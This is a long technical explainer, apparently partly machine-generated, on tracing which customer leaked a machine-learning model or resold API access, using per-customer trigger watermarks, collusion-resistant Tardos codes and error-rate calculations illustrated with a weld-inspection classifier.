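# Traitor tracing for machine-learning models: finding which customer is behind a leaked model or misused API access

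## What traitor tracing means for a machine-learning service

Traitor tracing is a family of methods for finding out which customer passed on something a seller had sold in confidence. The idea comes from cryptography, and its standard example is pay television. A broadcaster scrambles its signal, and each paying subscriber has a decoder with a secret key that unscrambles it. If every decoder holds the same key, a subscriber can copy and sell it, and a broadcaster that gets hold of a pirate decoder cannot tell whose key it contains. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) proposed schemes for finding the source of such leaks. *An Efficient Public Key Traitor Tracing Scheme* (Boneh and Franklin, 1999) summarises the approach as giving each subscriber a distinct set of keys that both unscrambles the broadcast and identifies the subscriber.

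In a simple version, the broadcaster encrypts each stretch of programme under a fresh random key and sends a header with it, which Naor and Pinkas (1998), in *Threshold Traitor Tracing*, call the enabling block. For each subscriber, the header contains a copy of the random key encrypted under that subscriber's personal key, so every subscriber can recover it and watch. To test a pirate decoder without breaking it open, the broadcaster can prepare a header in which only subscriber 37's entry is genuine and the rest is noise. If the picture still appears, the decoder contains subscriber 37's key. Such a header grows with the number of subscribers, so practical schemes give each subscriber a different subset of a smaller common pool of keys. Naor and Pinkas expected the possibility of tracing to deter subscribers from helping pirates. Where deterrence failed, the broadcaster could sue the traitor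 and disable the traced keys.

### Models and how customers reach them

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. A classifier is a model that returns one label from a fixed list. For example, a firm might sell 100 customers a classifier that gives each photograph of a welded joint one of ten labels: "sound" or one of nine kinds of defect. The model's weights are the numbers that determine which label it returns for each photograph. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's outputs mostly agree with the labels that people have already given to a set of photographs. Fine-tuning is further, usually shorter training on new examples, which a customer might do to adapt the classifier to the welds in its own factory. A language model also learns its weights from examples, but it produces text one fragment at a time, using a probability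 that it computes for every possible next fragment.

The firm can give customers the weights, install the model on their devices, or keep it on its own servers and offer a prediction API. A customer's software sends a photograph to this interface and gets back a label. Renting out models this way is called machine learning as a service. *PRADA* (2018), a paper on defending models against copying, describes a fee for each prediction as the usual commercial arrangement. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found that Google's minimum price was $0.50 per thousand queries.

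Tramèr and colleagues call a model white-box if users may download it and black-box if they can only query it. The same terms describe an investigator's access to a suspect model. A firm with white-box access can inspect the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs.

### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

Zhandry (2021), in *White Box Traitor Tracing*, treats traitor tracing as a special case of software watermarking, which hides a mark in a program so that it survives attempts to remove it. The idea carries over to machine learning because a classifier, like a decoder with a key inside, is a program with inputs and outputs. Zhandry also explains that in any such scheme, the users' keys must behave differently on some inputs. If they all behaved identically, a traitor could put the key through a sufficiently strong obfuscator, which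 rewrites a program to hide how it works, and no efficient method could then identify whose key it had been.

The firm can meet this condition by training 100 copies of its classifier that label ordinary photographs the same way but differ on a short secret list of odd ones, called triggers. Customer 37's copy might label a certain trigger "crack" where customer 38's copy labels it "porosity". When the firm finds a suspect service, it sends the service the triggers and compares the answers with its records, using codes and scores from coding theory.

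But a key is an exact object, unlike a model. In Boneh and Franklin's scheme, a pirate who holds several keys can make new working keys only by taking a kind of weighted average of the old ones, unless the pirate can solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Once the broadcaster extracts such a key from the pirate's decoder, it can compute exactly which original keys went into it. The procedure finds every contributor and never accuses an innocent subscriber, as long as the number of colluders stays below a limit chosen in advance.

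Averaging two copies of a neural network can weaken the marks planted to tell them apart. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *BlackCATT*, tested this in federated learning, where several data owners train a shared model without pooling their data. They planted different answers to trigger inputs in the copies of 20 participants, then averaged the weights of two copies. The merged model remained accurate on ordinary images, but its accuracy on the planted triggers fell drastically. The colluders needed no training data and very little computing to do this. The answers in this test were planted naively, with no defence against averaging, so the result shows the problem but not how well a better planting method would work.

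Pirates can also degrade a model more than a television decoder without making it worthless. Naor and Pinkas argued that a decoder that works 90% of the time is nearly worthless, because few people would pay for television that loses one minute in ten. A broadcaster can therefore ignore bad decoders and concentrate on good ones. A classifier's value doesn't drop as sharply when it gets slightly worse, so a pirate who loses a little accuracy while removing the marks from a weld-inspection model can still sell it.

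After tracing a leaked television key, a broadcaster can change the encryption and shut out the pirate decoders, because the key is useless without the broadcast. A firm cannot disable a leaked classifier this way, because the copy needs nothing further from the firm to keep working. Tracing can still identify the customer who leaked it and perhaps deter other customers from doing the same.

### Proving ownership and tracing a customer

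A watermark is a mark deliberately embedded in a model or a text to show where it came from. Much of the work on marking models tries to establish whether a suspect model is the firm's, which is a simpler problem than tracing. The same mark in every copy is enough for that. If the firm plants the same trigger answers in all 100 copies and a suspect service reproduces them, the firm has good evidence that the service runs its classifier, but any of the 100 copies could be the source. To trace the leak, the firm needs a different mark for each customer.

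How an owner distributes a model determines whether they can identify only the model or also whose copy it is. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an open release, where everybody downloads the same file, from a semi-open one, where the owner supplies the model separately to several companies that host it. In an open release, the owner can check only whether a given service is running the model. In a semi-open release, the owner can fine-tune each host's copy to give its own secret replies to secret prompts, then check for compliance through an API if the hosts offer the model to the public. Nasery and colleagues warn that having separate copies also makes it possible for the hosts to collude.

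Researchers use "fingerprint" in two senses, which causes much confusion. In the older literature on traitor tracing, a fingerprint is a deliberately embedded mark that differs from copy to copy. In work on the ownership of neural networks, as Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues note, it usually means an inherent property of a trained model. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) report in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* that recent papers on language models have begun to call planted triggers fingerprints as well. They therefore use the word for both, with "intrinsic" for natural traits and "invasive" for planted marks.

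A natural trait, such as a characteristic mistake on photographs that lie near the border between two labels, is present in every copy of the same file. It can help prove ownership, but it cannot show which customer a copy came from. A customer fingerprint can show this because it is a watermark that differs from customer to customer.

### Three ways to pass a model on

Suppose the firm has given each customer a copy of the weights, and customer 37 sells its copy to a company that puts it behind a website. The firm doesn't know about the sale, but it notices a new service that sorts weld photographs suspiciously well. It can buy queries from that service like anyone else, and it has a record of what each of the 100 copies answers to each trigger. Customer 37 may have fine-tuned the copy before selling it, pruned it (set many of its weights to zero), or averaged it with customer 38's. Rodríguez-Lois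 and Pérez-González (2023), in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, point out that one person can average two copies without an accomplice by signing up as two customers.

A leak of this kind became public in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a language model under the name miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users began to suspect that it came from the French company Mistral because it used Mistral's prompt format. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who then blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. Mensch described the leaked model as an old one, "quantised (and watermarked)"; quantising stores the weights as shorter numbers so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. He did not say whether the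 watermark differed between customers or whether Mistral had used it to find the source, so the episode is good evidence that copies leak through customers but no evidence either way on whether tracing works.

If the firm keeps the weights on its own servers, Customer 37 can still send many photographs through the API, store the labels that come back, and train a model of its own on the pairs. The new model is called a surrogate model, and training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Tramèr and colleagues showed that copying a simple model through an API could take few queries and little time. Their easiest case was logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each of *d* input numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a confidence value. It has *d* + 1 unknown numbers. Each confidence value that the API returns can be turned back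 into the sum behind it, which gives one equation in those unknowns, so about *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues recovered one such model from Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. On BigML, a similar service, they used 4,013 queries to copy a decision tree, which classifies by a branching series of tests. They had trained the target models in their own accounts. A large neural network has far too many weights to solve for in this way, so a surrogate of one will usually be an approximation. An approximation can still be good enough to sell, and language-model providers reported large copying campaigns through their APIs in 2026.

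Here the firm can observe more at first than it can with a leaked copy, because its logs hold every query from every account and every answer it returned. But a long run of weld photographs looks much the same whether the customer is inspecting welds or training a rival model. The firm can also query the surrogate once it is on the market, but the surrogate's weights are new, so they don't contain a mark placed in the firm's own weights. The surrogate also lacks the trigger answers, unless customer 37 happened to send something that produced them. The firm therefore has to put the mark in its ordinary answers, and because all 100 customers query the same model, it has to vary those answers slightly from account to account. For language models, Xu and colleagues distinguish text watermarking, which puts a signal into the generated text so that its origin can be checked, from model watermarking,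 which marks the model itself. The firm's signal doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the firm would want to put it into text and later find it in somebody else's model.

Customer 37 might instead sell access, either by sharing its login or by running a website that forwards strangers' photographs to the firm's API and returns the labels. No copy of the model exists outside the firm's servers, and triggers built into the model are of little help because they give the same answers through every account. But the reseller's traffic still reaches the firm, so the firm can submit an unusual photograph through the reseller's site and check its logs for the account that sends it. The search is harder if the reseller alters the photographs or spreads them over many accounts. If the firm finds the account, closing it cuts off that supply, much as disabling a key does in television.

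Naor and Pinkas deliberately left out of their scheme the subscriber who passes on the unscrambled programme instead of the key, which is the nearest television equivalent of API misuse. They judged that a pirate broadcasting station would be expensive and risky to run. They made a similar argument about online databases, where the pirate would have to copy everything and keep the copy up to date. The argument does not apply well to models. A reseller of API access copies nothing and always has the current version, and a customer training a surrogate needs only a sample of answers, because the surrogate generalises from them.

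### Why black-box evidence matters

Tracing is easier if the investigator can open the suspect model's weights, because weights have room for a longer mark and averaging affects that mark predictably. In Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González's scheme, the firm projects the weights of one layer into a mathematical space, assigns each customer a separate direction in that space, and trains each customer's copy so that its projected weights point in that direction. If *c* customers average their copies equally and do nothing else, the expected signal is 1/√*c* along each colluder's direction (about 0.71 for two colluders and 0.5 for four) and zero along an innocent customer's.

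However, someone who runs a pirated model as a service has no reason to publish the weights, and Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues think a suspect's weights are unlikely to be available for inspection. The Mistral leak was an exception, since the leaker posted the files. Even access to the program may not be enough to identify the source. Zhandry notes that most recent cryptographic schemes trace only by querying the program, because deliberately obscured code is so hard to analyse.

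Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González proposed a two-stage approach in which the owner first identifies at least one traitor through queries, then uses that evidence to demand access to the weights and looks there for the remaining colluders. Three years later, in 2026, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues were more sceptical of plans that rely on eventual inspection, because access is not guaranteed. The later position seems safer to plan around. Inspection depends on what a contract or a court will compel, and a firm that designs its marks assuming it will have access to the weights has very little if it never gets that access.

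Black-box evidence is scarce, though. A classifier with ten labels can sort customers into at most ten groups with one trigger, so two triggers could tell 100 customers apart if the model made no errors. Because models do make errors and customers may collude, the firm needs more triggers. With a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González needed 18 queries on average to find a single leaker among 100 users. Each query may cost money and may make the pirate suspicious. It also exposes the trigger, and the pirate can then block it or retrain the model to answer it at random. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume, as a worst case, that the owner can use each trigger only once.

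## Setting the design goals and the error limits

Before the weld-inspection firm trains its 100 copies, it has to decide what the marks must survive, how many customers they must tell apart and how often it can accept a wrong result. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) lists seven requirements for watermarks in neural networks, and Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González adopt the same seven for tracing. The last three rows of the table cover the requirements that tracing adds. In *DAWN*, Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) also call for linking and collusion resistance when a provider marks API answers.

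| Requirement | What the firm needs | The failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The mark survives ordinary processing, such as fine-tuning and pruning | A customer adapts its copy to its own factory, and the firm can no longer read the mark |
| Security | Nobody can remove the mark on purpose without badly damaging the model | A pirate who knows the method erases the mark and sells a working classifier |
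| Fidelity | A marked copy does its main task about as well as an unmarked one | Honest customers pay for a classifier that overlooks cracks |
| Capacity | The mark holds enough information for the number of customers | Two customers have the same mark |
| Integrity | The firm rarely finds a mark that isn't there or misses one that is | The firm accuses someone over a model that a rival trained independently |
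| Generality | The method works on other networks and tasks | A method that works on handwritten digits fails on weld photographs |
| Efficiency | Marking and checking need little extra computing | Protecting 100 copies costs more than a leak would |
| Linking | The mark leads to one customer | The firm can prove the model is its own but not who leaked it |
| Collusion resistance | The mark still leads to a guilty customer after several combine their copies | Customers 37 and 38 average their copies, and the evidence leads to nobody, or to customer 52 |
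| Few exposed triggers | The firm can decide after a small number of queries | The pirate learns the triggers and disables them |

A mark can be robust without being secure. Li, Wang and Barni report tests of an early method for writing a message into a model's weights. The message survived 20 epochs of fine-tuning (20 passes through the training data) with no wrong bits. But writing a second message of 256 bits into the model, using the same method with a different key, made much of the first unreadable.

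Robustness is also of little use without integrity. *SoK* (2021), a review of watermarks for image classifiers, notes that a test that always reports a mark is perfectly robust, since no attack can change its result. Such a test is useless because it can't distinguish a marked model from an unmarked one. According to Li, Wang and Barni, an owner can easily design a mark that is always detectable in an unaltered copy, but cannot guarantee that the test will never find the mark in somebody else's model. The owner can only estimate how often this will happen and make the rate acceptably small.

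Methods for tracing classifiers through queries while allowing for collusion have lacked generality. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues note that earlier work used only a shallow network and handwritten digits. They found that in more complex networks, a merged copy's answers to the triggers often bear little relation to those of the originals.

### Triggers that work only once

A firm may have to prove ownership of a model several times, because a pirate can sell the same stolen model to several companies. Li, Wang and Liew (2021), in *Merkle-Sign*, describe a "spoil attack" that exploits an earlier proof. The pirate watches the owner prove ownership and learns the triggers and the expected answers. It then trains its copy to give random labels to those triggers and sells the altered copy. The owner can no longer use those triggers to prove ownership of that copy. Li, Wang and Liew knew of no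 watermarking scheme at the time that was secure against this attack.

A pirate who runs the suspect service can find the triggers in its logs without attending a hearing. The pirate must pick them out from other customers' photographs, which is easy if the triggers are patterns of random noise. Li, Wang and Liew add that such patterns resemble one another, so training a model to forget some of them may damage others that the firm has not used yet.

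Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González's remedy is to use each trigger only once, so the firm needs a stock of them. They planted 1,000, enough to trace about 55 single leakers at their average of 18 queries each. Clearing an innocent model took an average of 301 queries with one setting of their code and 226 with another, so three or four innocent services could use up the whole stock. An innocent service has little reason to record the triggers or pass them on, but the firm doesn't know in advance which services are innocent.

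The firm could also give each customer a separate set of triggers. In Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González's comparison, this exposed about six triggers per customer instead of 18, which leaves a little more in reserve against the spoil attack. But the firm would have to test every customer's set, which took 600 queries instead of 18 with 100 customers.

### Naming one traitor or all of them

Most tracing schemes have a catch-one goal, which is to name at least one customer in a colluding group without naming anyone innocent. A catch-all goal requires the firm to name every colluder, which no scheme can guarantee from a single pirated model. If customers 37 and 38 pool their copies but sell 37's copy almost unchanged, nothing in the pirated model's answers implicates 38. One name may still be enough, since it gives the firm somebody to question and perhaps a way to obtain the weights through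 legal action.

Catching every traitor is more realistic when the coalition depends on a continuing supply from the provider. *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (Laarhoven, Doumen and colleagues, 2011) presents schemes that trace and disconnect an entire coalition. The provider cuts off each traitor it identifies, and the rest must continue with what they still receive. The number of marks needed grows with the square of the number of traitors, but only with the logarithm of the number of users. This approach suits API resale better than a leaked classifier, because the firm cannot cut off a leaked classifier but can close one API account and see which account the traffic moves to.

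Under either goal, the firm has to choose how many colluders to plan for. Meerwald-Stadler, in *Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution*, doubts that providers need protection against coalitions of every size, because large ones are hard to form unnoticed. That seems right for groups of strangers, but it is less reassuring when one company can open several accounts. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González designed their scheme for up to six colluders.

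### How many triggers it takes

A trigger with *q* possible labels carries at most log₂(*q*) bits of information, or about 3.3 bits for ten labels. Telling a million customers apart takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits, so the firm would need at least six ten-label triggers. Six such triggers allow 10⁶ different codewords, or lists of answers.

Six triggers would give every customer a different codeword, but they would be no use as evidence. A million customers would take up all million codewords, so any six answers would exactly match some customer's codeword. The firm would accuse an innocent customer if the leaked copy got one answer wrong, or if the firm tested a rival's independently trained classifier.

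The extra triggers make a chance match unlikely. Suppose the firm draws each label uniformly at random from the ten possible labels. An innocent customer's codeword then agrees with the suspect model on one trigger with probability 1/10, and on all *t* triggers with probability 10⁻ᵗ. The firm therefore needs 12 triggers, all matching, to reduce the probability of a chance match to 1 in 10¹².

A pirated model will probably not match on every trigger. Szyller and colleagues allow for errors with the binomial formula, which gives the probability of at least *k* chance matches in *t* queries as the sum, for *i* from *k* to *t*, of C(*t*, *i*) × (1/*q*)ⁱ × (1 − 1/*q*)ᵗ⁻ⁱ, where C(*t*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* triggers out of *t*. With ten labels and 20 queries, the firm needs 16 matches to bring this probability below 1 in 10¹². Tolerating four wrong answers therefore takes eight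 more queries.

This arithmetic assumes that the firm chose the labels independently of the triggers, a condition Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues also set for their own error limit. If the firm instead gave each trigger a plausible label, unrelated classifiers might often give those labels too. If they did so 40% of the time, the chance of 12 matches would be 0.4¹², or about 1 in 60,000, rather than 1 in 10¹².

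### Limiting false accusations among many suspects

Any rule for accusing customers involves a tradeoff between false accusations and missed culprits. *Universal Fingerprinting* (2008), a theoretical paper on tracing codes, describes the extremes of accusing every user and accusing none, and recommends fixing a maximum false accusation rate for legal reasons. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues (2006), in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, warn that unless this rate is extremely small, every accusation becomes dubious, including the correct ones.

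They also distinguish the chance that the firm accuses a particular innocent customer from the chance that it accuses any innocent customer. If the first chance is at most ε for each of *n* innocent customers, the expected number of false accusations is at most *n*ε, and so is the chance of making at least one. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González set ε at 1 in a million. For 100 innocent customers, this keeps the overall chance at or below 1 in 10,000. For a million, it allows up to one expected false accusation per investigation. If each customer's risk were exactly at the limit and independent of the others', the firm would accuse at least one innocent customer in 63% of investigations.

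A large provider therefore has to divide the overall limit by the number of customers. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, give an example with a million users and an overall limit of 1 in 1,000, which leaves 1 in a billion for each user. Meeting that limit with ten labels takes nine perfect matches. An overall limit of 1 in a million would take 12. Ten times as many customers require only one more match.

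The firm also has to account for the number of models it tests when it sets the error limit. If it screens 1,000 innocent services a year against 100 customers, and limits the chance of a false match to 1 in a million per comparison, the chance of at least one false accusation that year can be as high as 1 in 10.

### How many misses the firm can accept

Much of the tracing literature accepts a far higher miss rate. Blayer and Tassa consider it much worse to accuse an innocent user than to let a pirate go undetected once, and suggest that the miss rate could be one half or even more because pirates tend to repeat themselves. If each act goes untraced with probability *m*, the expected number of acts up to and including the first one traced is 1/(1 − *m*), which is two at a miss rate of one half and four at three quarters. Škorić and colleagues similarly assume that an owner can collect evidence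 from several films or songs over time. Accepting more misses also reduces the number of marks needed. In Škorić and colleagues' calculations for Tardos codes, a family of randomly generated codewords, it roughly halved the required codeword length.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González apply the argument to models and say that tracing remains a deterrent as long as the miss rate is at most one half. They found no misses in their experiments, including among 2,500 simulated groups of six colluders, but acknowledged that this made the real-world miss rate hard to estimate.

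The argument probably does not apply to models as it does to films. A film pirate has to leak every new film, but a customer who leaks a classifier may need to do it only once. Even if customer 37 leaks a second version, the chance of a second miss may be higher than one half, because the fine-tuning that removed the marks the first time may well remove them again.

Deterrence also requires a traitor who has something to lose, and a customer who signed up under a false name may not expect to pay any penalty. Suppose customer 37 can sell its copy for $50,000. At a miss rate of one half, the sale is profitable on average unless the penalty for being caught exceeds $100,000. But the miss rate covers only the services that the firm finds and tests. If the firm finds and tests half of the services running leaked copies, and half of its accusations lead to a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $400,000.

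The traitor must also be unable to measure the risk of being caught. A traitor who has learned enough of the triggers from an earlier investigation can test a copy before selling it and keep altering it until the marked answers disappear. The miss rate for that traitor could be close to 1, whatever the average. A miss rate of one half is therefore easier to justify for a reseller of API access, who has to keep operating and can be tested again, than for a single leak of the weights. For leaked weights, the limit of 1 in 1,000 that Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González used in their design is a better target.

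### Where the goals conflict

Li, Wang and Barni draw the trade-off between capacity, fidelity and robustness as a triangle, and *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) describes much the same conflict as a "trilemma". An owner can make a mark more robust by repeating it or adding error-correcting symbols, but both use capacity that could have held more information. With triggers, capacity is limited because the model has to memorise each one as an exception without getting worse at its ordinary work.

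The amount of accuracy lost to marking varies widely. In Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González's small digit classifier, planting 1,000 triggers lowered accuracy only from 97.64% to 97.52%. Li, Wang and Liew kept adding marks to trained models until the error rate doubled. ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, held 612 marks made from random patterns before its error rate on a standard set of small photographs rose from 8.5% to 17%. A five-layer network held seven. Few firms would accept twice as many errors, so these counts are better treated as upper limits than as targets. Marks written directly into the weights of ResNet-50 reduced accuracy much less, and the model held at least 10,000 of them, but the firm cannot read those marks through an API.

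Using more triggers also lets the firm tolerate more wrong answers, but the pirate may learn any trigger the firm sends. Triggers that look like ordinary weld photographs would be harder to spot. However, when customers merge their copies, the merged model tends to give such a photograph its correct label instead of any label the firm planted, so the firm needs more queries to reach the same confidence.

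## Assigning codes and deciding when to accuse

The firm can give each customer a private set of triggers, or it can use one list for everybody and give each copy different answers. Private sets took many more queries in Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González's comparison because the firm has to test them one customer at a time.

With a shared list, if a suspect service labels trigger 1 "crack", that is evidence against every customer whose copy gives "crack" and in favour of all the others. One query therefore updates all 100 suspicion scores.

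A shared list also makes it easier to reason about collusion. If customers 37 and 38 average their copies and the trigger sets are private, only one copy has a planted answer to any given trigger, and the other may shift the merged model towards a label that incriminates nobody. With a shared list, both copies have a planted answer to every trigger, so the firm can hope that the merged model's answer will point to one of the two customers.

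### What colluders can change

Under the marking assumption, a copy merged from several colluders' copies answers each trigger only with a label that at least one of those copies gives. If customer 37's copy gives "crack" and customer 38's gives "porosity", the merged copy may give either, but not "slag". If both give "crack", the merged copy does too.

The assumption comes from work on films and music, where the seller hides one symbol of a customer's codeword in each short segment. Simone and Škorić (2011), in *Accusation probabilities in Tardos codes*, explain that colluders find the marks by comparing their copies, so they can tamper only with segments that differ. In the "restricted digit model", which matches the rule above, they can only choose among the versions they hold for each of those segments. Other models also let them erase the symbol or replace it with an arbitrary one. For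 a classifier, erasing a symbol would mean refusing to answer a trigger, and replacing it with an arbitrary one would mean returning a label that no colluder's copy gives.

For films, the assumption holds because a segment that looks the same in every copy gives colluders nothing to act on. For neural networks, it is only a tendency. Averaging changes every weight, including the weights behind answers on which the colluders' copies agree, so the merged network may not keep those answers. In Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González's tests with a small network, the violation rate ranged from zero to 31.7%, depending on what the pirates did. However, model pirates know less than film pirates. They can see that their weights differ, but not which inputs are triggers, so they cannot choose an answer for each trigger as the theory allows.

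### Why serial numbers fail

Suppose the firm numbers its customers from 00 to 99 and uses the ten labels as digits. One trigger encodes the tens digit and another encodes the units digit. Customer 37's copy outputs 3 and 7, and customer 42's outputs 4 and 2. If the two customers merge their copies, the merged model can satisfy the marking assumption and still output 3 and 2, which is customer 32's codeword.

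Repeating the digits doesn't help, because the colluders' digits can still be recombined into other customers' numbers. With ten triggers for each digit, the merged copy might split its answers evenly between 3 and 4 on the first ten and between 7 and 2 on the rest. Customers 32, 37, 42 and 47 would then each match half of the answers, and the firm could not tell the two guilty customers from the two innocent ones. If the firm draws all 20 answers at random for each customer, an innocent customer matches about two of the merged copy's answers by chance, while two colluders who contribute equally match about 11 each.

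Random codewords can still lead the firm to accuse an innocent customer, and in some settings no code can rule this out. With three customers and only two labels, at least two customers have the same label on each trigger. A pirated model that always gives this majority label could have come from any pair of customers, because every pair includes at least one customer with that label. No customer belongs to all three pairs, so any accusation might be wrong. The firm has to accept some chance of error and make it small.

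Dan Boneh and James Shaw worked out how to do this in the 1990s. Their basic code uses two labels, say "sound" and "crack", and arranges the triggers in blocks, one fewer than the number of customers. Customer 5's copy answers "sound" in blocks 1 to 4 and "crack" from block 5 onwards. The other copies switch at different points, so only customer 5's answers change between blocks 4 and 5. Because the firm keeps secret which trigger belongs to which block, colluders who don't include customer 5 cannot tell the triggers in these two blocks apart, and their pirated model should answer "crack" about equally often in both. A marked imbalance is evidence against customer 5.

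Resisting collusion requires a longer code. In *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, Peikert, shelat and Smith put the length of Boneh and Shaw's code on the order of *c*³ log(1/ε), where *c* is the number of colluders and ε is the chance of error. Going from two colluders to six therefore multiplies the length by 27. A longer code needs more triggers, each of which takes training effort and a query.

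### Block designs for a known attack

A code can be far shorter if the firm knows exactly how colluders will combine their copies. For example, *DeepMarks* (Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, 2019) assumes that colluders average their copies, and uses codes based on balanced incomplete block designs. The marks are in the model's weights, so an investigator needs white-box access to read them.

Such a design arranges *v* points in groups of *k*, called blocks, so that every pair of points appears together in the same number of blocks. In DeepMarks that number is one, which gives (*v*² − *v*)/(*k*² − *k*) blocks. Each customer gets a block, and the customer's codeword has a 0 at each point in the block and a 1 everywhere else. For example, seven points in blocks of three give seven blocks, such as 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356, and so seven customers with seven-bit codewords.

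Chen and colleagues write each bit into the weights as +1 or −1 along a secret direction. When two customers average their copies, a position where both have +1 stays at +1, and a position where they differ falls to about zero. If the firm reads only clearly positive values as 1, the merged copy has a 1 exactly where both colluders had a 1. Suppose the customers with blocks 123 and 145 collude. The merged copy has 0 at points 1 to 5 and 1 at points 6 and 7. Of the seven blocks, only 123 and 145 contain neither 6 nor 7, so the firm has found both colluders.

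A design with blocks of size *k* identifies every member of a group of up to *k* − 1 colluders. The seven-point design has blocks of size 3, so it can fail when three customers collude. If the customer with block 246 joins the other two, only point 7 keeps its 1. Four blocks avoid point 7, and averaging any three of those four copies gives the same result. Any one of the four customers could therefore be innocent, so the firm cannot safely accuse any of them.

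A larger design, with 49 points in blocks of seven, needs only 49 bits per customer to serve 56 customers and catch every member of a group of six. A code that doesn't assume a particular attack needs several hundred ten-label triggers to catch just one member of such a group.

This efficiency depends on the colluders' copies combining in the expected way. Weights average, but a network's answers to triggers don't follow such a simple rule. If one copy answers 0 and the other 1, the merged network may give either. The colluders with blocks 123 and 145 might then produce a model with 0 at points 1, 2 and 4 only, which matches no customer and no pair. For this reason, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González considered block designs less suitable for black-box tracing and chose a family of codes that require no assumption about how colluders choose among their labels.

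### Drawing the codewords

Gábor Tardos introduced these codes in 2003 for two symbols, and later work extended them to any number *q* of symbols. The tracing schemes for classifiers rely on the analysis in *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited* (Oosterwijk and Škorić, 2012). Building the code takes two random draws.

The firm first draws a secret bias vector for each trigger, which is a list of *q* probabilities, one for each label, that add up to 1. One vector might assign "crack" a probability of 0.5, "porosity" 0.1 and the other eight labels 0.05 each. The vector comes from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to pick such probabilities at random. Its density is proportional to the product of *p*^(κ − 1) over all the labels. "Symmetric" means that the distribution favours no label in advance.

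The concentration κ determines how unevenly each vector divides probability among the labels. With ten labels and κ = 0.1, most vectors give one or two labels most of the probability. With κ = 100, nearly every probability is close to 0.1. A cutoff τ sets a minimum for each probability. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González set τ to *c*₀^(−2/(1 + κ)), where *c*₀ is the largest number of colluders they planned for. With *c*₀ = 6 and κ = 0.1, τ is 0.038, so every label's probability is between 0.038 and 0.658. They note that codes with three or more labels don't strictly need a cutoff, but it simplifies the proofs.

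The firm then draws each customer's label for each trigger from that trigger's bias vector. In the example, about half of all customers would get "crack" and one in ten would get "porosity". Because each customer's codeword is drawn independently, the firm can add customer 101 later by drawing from the same vectors, without retraining the first 100 copies. A block design can accommodate only a fixed number of customers.

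Lopsided vectors limit the colluders' choices, although a label that half the customers share is weak evidence against any one of them. Under the marking assumption, colluders who all have the same label on a trigger must output that label. With κ = 0.1 and no cutoff, six colluders would all have the same label on about 21% of triggers, compared with only 1 in 100,000 if labels were always equally likely. A cutoff of 0.038 makes the vectors more even and removes much of this advantage.

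The biases must also stay secret. Six colluders who compare their labels can see that four have "crack" and one has "porosity", but they can only guess how common each label is among all customers. If they knew, they could favour the common labels, which provide the weakest evidence.

### Scoring the answers

When the suspect service answers a trigger, the firm looks up the probability *p* that it had assigned to that label for that trigger. Each customer whose copy has the same label gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*), and every other customer loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A match adds 1 when *p* = 0.5, 3 when *p* = 0.1 and about 5 when *p* = 0.038, while a mismatch subtracts 1, 0.33 and 0.2 respectively. A match on a rare label is strong evidence because few innocent customers share it, while a mismatch means little because most customers have a different label.

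These amounts balance exactly for an innocent customer. The firm drew that customer's label at random, and the pirates never saw it, so it matches the service's answer with probability *p*. The expected score is

*p* × √((1 − *p*)/*p*) − (1 − *p*) × √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = √(*p*(1 − *p*)) − √(*p*(1 − *p*)) = 0.

The variance is *p* × (1 − *p*)/*p* + (1 − *p*) × *p*/(1 − *p*), which equals 1. Simone and Škorić point out that no other pair of scoring functions has both properties. After *t* triggers, an innocent customer's total therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √*t*, whichever labels the pirates chose.

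This calculation does not use the marking assumption. If merging scrambles some of the answers, guilty customers score lower and the firm may miss them, but an innocent customer's expected score stays at zero. The protection fails only if the pirated model's answers depend on the innocent customer's labels, for instance because the codebook leaked or the firm chose labels that any competent classifier would give.

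In the table below, customers 37 and 38 have merged their copies and customer 52 is innocent. Each customer's cell gives the label the firm assigned and the resulting change in score.

| Trigger | Suspect's answer | *p* of that answer | Customer 37 (colluder) | Customer 38 (colluder) | Customer 52 (innocent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crack | 0.1 | crack, +3.00 | porosity, −0.33 | slag, −0.33 |
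| 2 | porosity | 0.5 | porosity, +1.00 | porosity, +1.00 | porosity, +1.00 |
| 3 | undercut | 0.1 | sound, −0.33 | undercut, +3.00 | sound, −0.33 |
| 4 | slag | 0.2 | slag, +2.00 | crack, −0.50 | crack, −0.50 |
| 5 | crack | 0.2 | crack, +2.00 | crack, +2.00 | porosity, −0.50 |
| 6 | overlap | 0.1 | undercut, −0.33 | sound, −0.33 | slag, −0.33 |
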